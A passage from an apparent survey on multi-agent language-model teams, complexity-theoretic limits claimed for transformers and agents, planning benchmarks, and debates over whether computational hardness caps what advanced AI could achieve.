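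*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) starts from agents that use no conventions. At the first level, an agent takes a hint to mean only what it literally reveals about the cards. At each later level, it assumes that its partner plays at the level below, so separate training runs build up the same conventions in the same order. In three-player games, even first-level agents did better than Other-Play agents in cross-play, and agents at every level did better than Other-Play agents when paired with a bot that imitates human players. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) trains an agent with a varied population of partners so that it can't depend on the habits of one.

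### One language-model agent or several

Language-model agents can share information directly, but their messages use computation that a single agent could spend on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving each team about the same total budget as the single agent. The last two columns of the table give the change in success rate relative to one agent.

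| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions split into parallel parts. One agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third assessed operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. Crafting is sequential, since an agent has to look up the recipe, then place the materials, then make the item. Teams working on crafting tasks invented separate jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, which left less of their budget for the task.

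Coordination overhead ranged from 58% for agents that never messaged each other to 515% for teams with both a coordinator and direct messages. Teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all tasks and designs.

Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes this threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle. The threshold can't fully explain when teams help, since single agents had almost the same success rate on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but the best teams gained 81% on the first and 2% on the second.

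Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect losses. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team would write from that context. Since M is computed from C, it can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This assumes that the single agent has all the information and uses it perfectly. Long or noisy contexts weaken the second assumption, and the first fails if the agents start with different information, as in a Dec-POMDP.

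Their experiments used questions that require several facts and gave single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. At 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39.0% correctly on average, and the best type of team, a debate, answered 38.0%. Teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. Similarly, *PACE* (2026) cites a study in which taking the majority answer from independent attempts matched or beat debate in 93% of comparisons.

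### Teams of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

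The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. In a review of 50 failures, the most common cause (42%) was that an agent ignored what its partner had clearly told it.

Better organization removed most of this loss. *Relic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. One agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair organized by the Relic system solved 28. The organized pair did much better than the ordinary pair, but its lead over the single agent is too small to show that it was better. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes dividing the work before it starts. A planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents working at the same time,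 and orders the merges so that a change to a shared interface arrives before any code that depends on it.

In a more common arrangement, a lead agent delegates to workers. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but whose code they can't see. Teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Workers were most useful before any code existed, when they could explore different parts of the program's behaviour in parallel. When the lead delegated only this planning stage, the team matched the score of full delegation at half the cost. Letting agents message each other during the work did not raise scores, probably because the lead already received a report from every worker.

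These teams had larger budgets than the single agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) also compares scores at equal cost. On randomly chosen tasks, letting an agent delegate raised the share of hidden tests it passed by 1 to 5 percentage points but multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. The table shows the paper's results on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks.

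| Model | Tests passed by one agent | Gain from delegation | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 275% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 291% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | 176% |

Much of the gain from using teams came from extra checking. Single agents with GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped as soon as their own narrow tests passed. When one added sentence told the agent to examine the original program thoroughly first, its score rose by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. The newest model already worked longer before stopping, so a team could add less.

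Delegation can still be worthwhile in long projects. When Lyu and colleagues made agents keep working for hours, teams eventually overtook single agents at equal cost on two of three tasks, though clearly on only one. A single agent tended to keep reworking the same code, and restarting it with an empty conversation helped it progress faster. Teams can also save time. On a benchmark of Python libraries, they finished in 19 minutes on average, compared with 27 for a single agent.

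### Why these teams escape the worst case

Unlike the agents in the tiling game, most language-model teams can easily share what they find, but this does not guarantee that they pool all their observations. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical tasks, exchanging messages gave teams only part of the advantage of a controller that saw everything. The average success rate also fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, although it fell less for the strongest models.

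A coordinator helps by collecting that information in one place, but teams can succeed without one. Relic's pairs, which had no permanent leader, succeeded on 79.1% of tasks on the full CooperBench, compared with 74.4% for the best released system with a leader. Clear responsibility for each part of the work seems to matter more than who assigns it.

Language models may also start with shared conventions, because they learn from much of the same human writing. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams of models in Hanabi. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that mixed the two models scored between those averages, whereas scores often collapse when separately trained Hanabi agents play together. This is preliminary evidence from two older models, and both averages are low for the game.

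The standard of success is also less strict than in the tiling game. Lyu and colleagues score a program by the share of tests it passes, because almost no run on the hard tasks, with one agent or several, came close to passing every test.

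## Complexity limits claimed for language-model agents

Some critics argue that complexity theory makes certain failures of language-model agents unavoidable. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) bases this argument on how much computation a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, does for each word it writes. Sikka and Sikka apply their conclusion to models, agents built around them, and agents that check other agents' work.

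### The argument from computation per token

A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an input of N tokens, each represented inside the model by d numbers, Sikka and Sikka estimate that the model performs roughly N² · d operations, whatever the input is about. On their computer, a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token input, including a question about renewable energy and an algebra problem.

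Their second step uses the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. If one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some problems can be solved within the longer limit but not the shorter one. For example, some problems can be solved in time n³ but not in time n².

Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent, will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task correctly, so a correct answer alone would not refute them. They give these examples:

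- **Listing strings.** There are nᵏ strings of k tokens from a set of n.
- **Multiplying matrices.** The textbook method needs n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices.
- **Checking a travelling salesman's route.** With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and a brute-force check that one is the shortest compares it with all the others.

The last example supports their claim that if a task exceeds one agent's limit, a second agent with the same limit can't reliably check the result.

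### Problems with the examples

The matrix example does not exceed the limit. Two 100 × 100 matrices have 20,000 entries, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, and N² is at least 400 million. The textbook method needs only a million multiplications.

Listing all the strings takes exponential time on any computer, because the output is exponentially long. Sikka and Sikka make the same claim about counting them, but the count is nᵏ, which takes only a few multiplications to compute.

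Their route check deliberately excludes faster methods. An exact method from 1962 finds the shortest route through 20 cities in about 400 million steps, although its running time still grows exponentially with the number of cities. Many other checks are much easier than the task itself. For example, confirming that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres takes only 20 additions.

The time hierarchy theorem also proves only that some problems can't be solved within a given time limit. It doesn't show that these include booking travel or filing taxes, which Sikka and Sikka list among the uses of agents.

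### What a transformer can do in one token

Computation per token is limited, and in one respect the limit is tighter than N² · d implies. A transformer computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a longer input allows more operations in parallel but no more steps in sequence.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of fixed depth. If standard conjectures are true, such a transformer can't decide in general whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer can't combine two lookups, for example to find a person's grandparent in a family tree, if the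 tree is large enough. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports a later proof that transformers with several layers are also limited on certain tasks of this kind.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that a transformer can take more steps in sequence only by writing a token and reading it back as input. Reasoning models do this by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. When the researchers removed the chain, open-weight reasoning models fell to a baseline score on a problem that required many steps in sequence.

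### What changes when the model writes more

Sikka and Sikka compare the time a whole task requires with the computation a model does to produce one token. A model that writes T tokens does that computation T times, and each time it can use the tokens it has already written.

The proofs about chains of thought use Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. The transformer simulates it by writing one token per step, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. At the next step, the transformer uses its earlier tokens to find what the machine last wrote at its current position. The table shows what this makes possible for an input of length n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved most of these results.

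| Tokens before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need very little memory (proportional to log n) |
| Proportional to n | All that a finite-state machine can solve, and none that need much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | All that any computer can solve |

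The last row comes from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

The time hierarchy theorem also applies to the number of tokens. In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, used it to prove that

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)) for every ε > 0,

where CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes/no problems that transformers can solve with a number of tokens proportional to r(n), and r(n) is at least n. For example, some problems are out of reach with n tokens but solvable with n^1.1. The theorem that Sikka and Sikka use to argue for a fixed limit therefore also shows that the limit moves when the model writes more.

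Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit they claim, though they call this an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. The Turing-machine proofs undercut one of their reasons, that a single step might need more computation than one token allows, because the proofs break every computation into steps small enough for one token. Their other reason, that token budgets are too small for many complex tasks, is sound. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the textbook method would take at least a billion tokens if the model wrote out every multiplication.

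### Code, solvers and memory

An agent with a computer can avoid that work by writing a few lines of code, and an ordinary processor can do a billion multiplications in about a second. It can also pass a route problem to a specialized solver. The limit on computation per token then applies only to writing the program and reading the result.

Sikka and Sikka mention composite systems, which combine a model with other components, as one way to mitigate the limits. They add that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". These statements are hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers agents, since an agent also calls its model many times and often uses tools.

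Memory is a separate constraint. An ordinary chain of thought keeps every step in the model's context, the text it can read at one time, so a long computation needs a long context. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets a small transformer erase the details of a finished sub-problem and keep only the answer. On quantified formulas with ten variables, this cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649, and the model solved all 100 test formulas. With this method, a polynomial context is enough for every problem in PSPACE. The method saves memory but not time, because the model may still have to write exponentially many tokens.

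These theorems show that suitable transformers exist, not that training will find them. Some also let the model's numerical precision increase with the length of the computation. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single fixed transformer with limited precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. It also proves that an agent made of such transformers, an external memory, a loop and simple tools can carry out any computation. An analysis of agents should therefore cover the whole system.

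A language-model agent computes each token in polynomial time, so if it writes polynomially many tokens and runs only polynomial-time tools, it is a polynomial-time algorithm. If P differs from PSPACE, no such agent can solve every instance of a PSPACE-hard problem, such as finding the best policy for a POMDP with a short horizon. The same limit applies to all polynomial-time software, so it gives no reason to expect language-model agents to plan worse than other such programs.

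### Blocks-world benchmarks

Early tests of language models on planning seemed to support the critics. PlanBench, a widely used benchmark, includes blocks-world problems that have at most 5 blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer, and early models often failed them.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including blocks-world problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In a second version of the tasks, they replaced all action and object names with random strings. The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

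| Solver | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift-control problem. On blocks-world problems, Gemini often used the simple method of moving every block to the table first. Any valid plan counted, so the models didn't have to find the shortest one. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and classical planners are still much better at it.

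The comparison favors the models in computing resources, since the classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task, while the models needed large clusters of processors. The planner also did much better in some domains, such as one about planetary rovers, where it solved 31 of 45 tasks and Gemini solved 16.

The experiments with random names help separate complexity from other causes of failure. Renaming the actions doesn't change the set of valid plans or the work a planning algorithm has to do, so complexity theory can't explain a drop in success after renaming. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports such a drop, from 67.5% to 40.0%, for a language model on small blocks-world problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's smaller drop, from 245 tasks to 231, suggests that stronger models depend less on familiar words, although Gemini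 recognized four of the eight domains even with random names.

Newer models have nearly solved PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench datasets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with a system that translates each task into a formal planning language, it reached 100% on three of the datasets and over 90% on the fourth.

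### Apple's puzzle study

Sikka and Sikka also cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), an Apple study that tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles at increasing sizes. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had not used up their budgets of up to 64,000 tokens. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

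One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a simple rule gives each move, so the puzzle tests long, accurate execution more than search.

Lawsen (2025) objects in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, that the models may have run out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. But most models failed before nine disks, and even nine disks need only about 5,000 tokens, so the token limit can't be the whole explanation. Lawsen argues that the models cut their answers short, and cites outputs that described a pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long".

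When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This is weak evidence of planning ability, because there were few trials and the program is a standard textbook exercise. It does show that a model able to run code could have solved the puzzle.

The objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, invalidates the results for its larger sizes. The player has to ferry pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the study counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also notes that some instances were unsolvable.

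Better memory has since allowed models to solve larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained a small transformer to handle one instruction at a time. The model replaces "move five disks from A to C" with three instructions: move four disks from A to B, move the fifth from A to C, and move the four from B to C. The surrounding software stores the pending instructions and shows the model only the next one. This system solved puzzles with up to 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

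### Compounding errors

Long tasks can defeat an agent even when every step is easy. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes T steps with probability

pᵀ.

If each step independently succeeds with probability p = 0.99, the chance that every step succeeds is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. This limit on reliability is unrelated to complexity classes, since it applies equally to copying out a list of numbers.

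The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it checks every step, notices 90% of its mistakes and redoes those steps, about one step in 1,000 still contains a mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. If it notices 99%, the chance is about 99%.

Some tasks also let an agent recover later, as when a programmer fixes a bug that a test reveals. In a simple model, an agent on the right track goes wrong at each step with probability ε, and an agent on the wrong track recovers with probability c. Over a long run, the share of time it spends on the wrong track is

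ε / (c + ε).

With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the chance that the agent is on the wrong track at the end is about 2%, however long the task is. Without recovery, the agent would almost certainly end a long enough task on the wrong track. Recovery requires both a signal that something is wrong and a way to undo it. A failing test gives a programmer both, but an agent that sends money to the wrong account may have neither.

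The formula can also be too optimistic, because errors may become more frequent as the chain of thought gets longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on list-rearranging puzzles. GPT-4o solved 78% of the 10-step puzzles. At a constant error rate, it would have solved about 47% of the 30-step puzzles, but it solved only 34%. A simple search program solves such puzzles in under a tenth of a second, so their complexity was not the obstacle. Across 12 models, accuracy was 17–42% with a chain of thought alone and 76–94% with tools. GPT-4o is an old model, but these results show why it helps to keep exact records outside the model.

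### Results on real projects

Puzzles with exact rules are a narrow test of what agents can do. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

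The best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects, and the scores alone don't show why. A complexity limit is unlikely to be the reason. Human freelancers had already completed these projects, which suggests that the work doesn't require exact solutions to huge worst-case problems. Such a limit also wouldn't have changed during the 13 months in which the best score rose sixteenfold, so it can't explain that rise.

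## Does planning hardness cap what advanced AI could achieve?

Some writers use hardness results to argue that no AI, however advanced, could achieve much more than people do. This argument is broader than the one Sikka and Sikka make about transformers, because it covers anything that computes. It goes roughly like this:

1. Most important tasks contain hard problems, such as planning with incomplete information.
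2. The resources an agent needs to solve a hard problem grow exponentially with the problem's size.
3. An agent with more intelligence or hardware can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than people can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and the difference stays small over time.
5. Advanced AI therefore can't far exceed people.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, sets out a longer version of the argument that computational hardness limits AI, then rebuts it. Supporters usually defend only part of the argument. Gwern quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who points out that modelling molecules is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, expects that some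 mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, which will leave work for people.

Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that natural tasks will constrain a superintelligent AI just as they constrain people. He adds that engineers can build further barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. A long project can stall on one intractable step even if the AI completes all the others easily, so the argument doesn't need every task to be hard.

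### Approximate answers and altered tasks

One of Adams's examples of a hard problem is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Gwern notes that researchers have solved this exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. In planning, too, a program that translates tasks into satisfiability formulas solved a satellite task whose formula had almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. The search took 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

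An agent can also change the task. A warehouse robot that struggles to locate itself can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. These markings turn a POMDP into something close to an MDP, which is much easier to solve. An agent that chooses its own projects can avoid the intractable ones.

These options are not always available. Lusena and colleagues proved that even approximation is hard for some POMDPs, and an agent can't alter a task that an opponent controls.

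Naam's own example, protein folding, shows how a hard problem can have easy instances. Some versions of it take exponential time, but AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, accurately predicts the shapes of many natural proteins. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* objects that this doesn't make folding easy in general, because evolution had already narrowed the problem to proteins with an unusually regular structure. That is a fair point about arbitrary proteins, but biologists who study natural proteins only need a program that works on those.

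### What extra resources buy

Suppose an agent has enough computing power to solve problems up to size 100. The table shows the largest size it could solve with more computing power, depending on how the work grows with the size n.

| Growth of the work | With 1,000 times the computing power | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^(n/10) | 200 | 299 |
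| 2ⁿ | 110 | 120 |

The cap argument is right about the last row, where a million times as much hardware raises the size by only a fifth. But a smarter agent might find a better algorithm. At size 100, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, while one that takes 2^(n/10) needs 1,024. Both take exponential time, so a theorem that rules out polynomial time allows either. The attack that Anthropic's model found on the HAWK signature scheme was a large improvement of this sort.

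Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power. Gwern objects that a capable AI could acquire more, just as people have taken control of a large share of the biosphere's energy. It could also run as many copies of itself as its hardware allows. Training a world-class Go player takes more than 15 years, whereas copying AlphaZero to another computer takes almost no effort.

Copies help most with work that splits into independent parts, as the experiments with teams of language-model agents showed. On a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, a million copies can cut the time by at most a factor of a million.

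### Small advantages in competition

The argument also assumes that a small advantage at solving problems brings only a small reward. This is often false when agents compete. In chess, the Elo rating system predicts a player's average score per game as

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating was about 2882, and Gwern puts the chess program Komodo at 3358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an average score of 0.94 per game against Carlsen. If there were no draws, that would be its chance of winning each game, and it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

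Much smaller advantages also add up over many contests. An agent that wins 55% of individual contests wins a majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 contests more than 99.9% of the time. These figures assume the contests are independent and the opponent doesn't improve. The adversary that beat KataGo shows how much an opponent can gain by studying a program that doesn't change.

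A small gain can matter in business too. A shipping company with revenue of 100 and costs of 97 makes a profit of 3. If better planning cuts its costs by 1.5%, its profit rises by nearly half. But once its routes are within 0.05% of the shortest possible, better route planning can add almost nothing to its profit.

### How fast AI could improve itself

Naam mainly argues against a narrower claim, that an AI could rapidly design a series of ever more intelligent successors. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure follows if the AI does twice as much work as the team in the same time. Two units of work are enough for an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of 2.

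As Gwern points out, the AI could simply copy itself and get a successor that is 100% as intelligent. The 70% also applies only to a fixed amount of work. Given more time, a designer of intelligence I can build a mind of intelligence 2I in

(2I)² / I = 4I

units of time. The first doubling takes 4 units, the next 8 and the one after that 16. Progress therefore never runs away, but it has no ceiling either, and the first AI in the series is already more intelligent than its designers.

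The doublings would take even longer if the difficulty grew exponentially. In a 2016 discussion of Gwern's essay, lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who studies complexity theory, argued similarly that if people need 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, that AI might need another 100 years to improve its own design by a factor of two. Nobody has shown how the difficulty of designing intelligence grows, so these models illustrate only what could happen.

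Diminishing returns can also add up to large effects. By Gwern's figures, a human brain has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Gwern argues that each extra neuron added less intelligence than the last, but the total was enough for people to transform the planet.

### Problems that stay hard in practice

Lazygraduatestudent accepts many of Gwern's objections but argues that they go too far. Many problems are hard in practice, and complexity theory gives good reasons to think they always will be. One example is working out who would win from a random Go position, and by how much, if both sides played perfectly. The commenter suspects that a galaxy-sized quantum computer could not do this before the end of the universe. Another is predicting chaotic systems very accurately.

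The claim about Go is plausible but unproved, because Robson's theorem does not cover random positions on a 19 by 19 board.

Gwern replies that random Go positions don't come up naturally, and that an agent that can't predict a natural system such as the weather may be able to control it instead. Lazygraduatestudent answers that hard problems do come up naturally and that an agent can't always get around them. Their main example is cryptography, where good encryption could keep messages secret even from a superintelligent AI. Gwern answers that an attacker would target the devices at either end instead.

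They agree that a superintelligent AI would not be omnipotent, but disagree about how often it would meet a problem it could neither solve nor avoid. No theorem settles this. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) is closer to Gwern's view. It describes a world where AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable.

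The success of satisfiability solvers on industrial formulas also supports Gwern's view, at least for tasks that people already attempt. It is weaker evidence about tasks that people avoid because they look hopeless. An AI that tried to do far more than people do would face more of these tasks.

### Absolute and relative limits

The cap argument needs a relative limit, meaning that no agent can do much better than people. Hardness theorems support only an absolute limit, which is that no agent, human or machine, can find certain plans. They don't address how well people do. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Scott Aaronson argues that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in polynomial time, because they would only need better heuristics than people have.

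Hardness would limit how far AI could outperform people if people were already close to the best that any agent could feasibly do. If people earn 95 points on a task where the maximum is 100, no AI can beat them by more than about 5%. But people are more likely to be near the maximum when a task is easy. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can beat a careful player. Go is much harder, and programs have become much stronger than the best human players.

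People and AI can also perform equally because both fail, as is probably the case when trying to recover a well-protected cryptographic key by computation alone. Adams's barriers work this way. They could stop a superintelligent AI from opening a particular lock, but they would not limit it to human-level performance on other tasks.

Lazygraduatestudent also argues for a relative limit that doesn't depend on hardness. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. By analogy, a person with enough paper might be able to understand anything an AI can, only more slowly. If the person were a million times slower, the commenter's example, following one hour of the AI's reasoning would take 114 years. Gwern objects that the person would also need enough memory, and that simulating a mind by following rules is different from understanding it.

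### The claim that human-like AI is unlearnable

Another argument uses complexity theory to question whether machine learning can produce human-level AI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof that producing it this way is intractable. The proof assumes an engineer who has perfect data on human behavior and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

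The data are pairs of a situation s and a behaviour that a person might show in it. A situation is a string of n bits. Out of all possible behaviours B, only a subset Bₛ counts as human-like in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

Pr[ A(s) ∈ Bₛ ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the score of a random guess. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. If 8 of 1,024 behaviours are human-like, random guessing is right 0.78% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, a score of 0.79% is enough. The learning method also needs only a small chance of success, δ(n), which has the same kind of lower bound.

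The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It starts with data in which each n-bit string has a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to decide which is true. A fast learning method would make this possible:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
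2. Run the learning method many times, and test each resulting program on new samples.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a δ(n) probability of finding a program that beats chance. With δ(n) = 1/100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. If no perfect program exists, every short program fails the test. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable under standard assumptions, so the learning problem must be intractable too.

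Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims about the inevitable arrival of human-level AI are false. They describe current systems as "decoys" that look human-like in casual tests but behave differently from people in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building human cognition one piece at a time would not help, because combining the pieces would be intractable.

### The assumption about the data

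Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the data in the reduction need not relate to people. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail on the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and so fail to solve that problem. The reduction works only if the method must succeed on every distribution of data that a fast program can generate. Under that requirement, the theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

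The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, which may differ from method to method. But van Rooij and colleagues need to show that every fast method fails on the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares inferring the second claim from the first to calling one particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete.

He also points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" would leave the mathematics unchanged. The same proof would then show that no one can train a program to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although researchers have trained such programs since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

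Image classifiers succeed partly because of their inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. No bias suits every possible distribution, but one that suits human behaviour may exist, and a proof of intractability would have to show that no such bias exists.

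Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and her co-authors consider it important that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can generate. He replies that this restriction still allows data unlike anything people produce, such as the outputs of a cryptographic function. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it contains hard cases of this kind.

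People sometimes carry out complex algorithms, but usually with pen and paper. If the data include their written steps, the algorithm may become easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret encryption key, learning fails because of the missing information rather than the algorithm's complexity.

The objection defeats the proof as it stands, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable. Language models predict what people write far better than chance, which is further evidence that human data are unlike the hard instances. Their success can't strictly conflict with a theorem about arbitrarily large n, but it makes it harder to believe that human behaviour is as unlearnable as the proof requires.

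### Five kinds of sceptical argument

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by the limit each one relies on.

| Type of limit | Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
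| Complexity | Producing it would take too much computation | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| Learnability | Models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues |
| Capacity | Models of this type can't represent it | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | It is not a computational process | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone can't teach meaning |

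(The frame problem is roughly the problem of working out what an action changes and what it leaves the same.)

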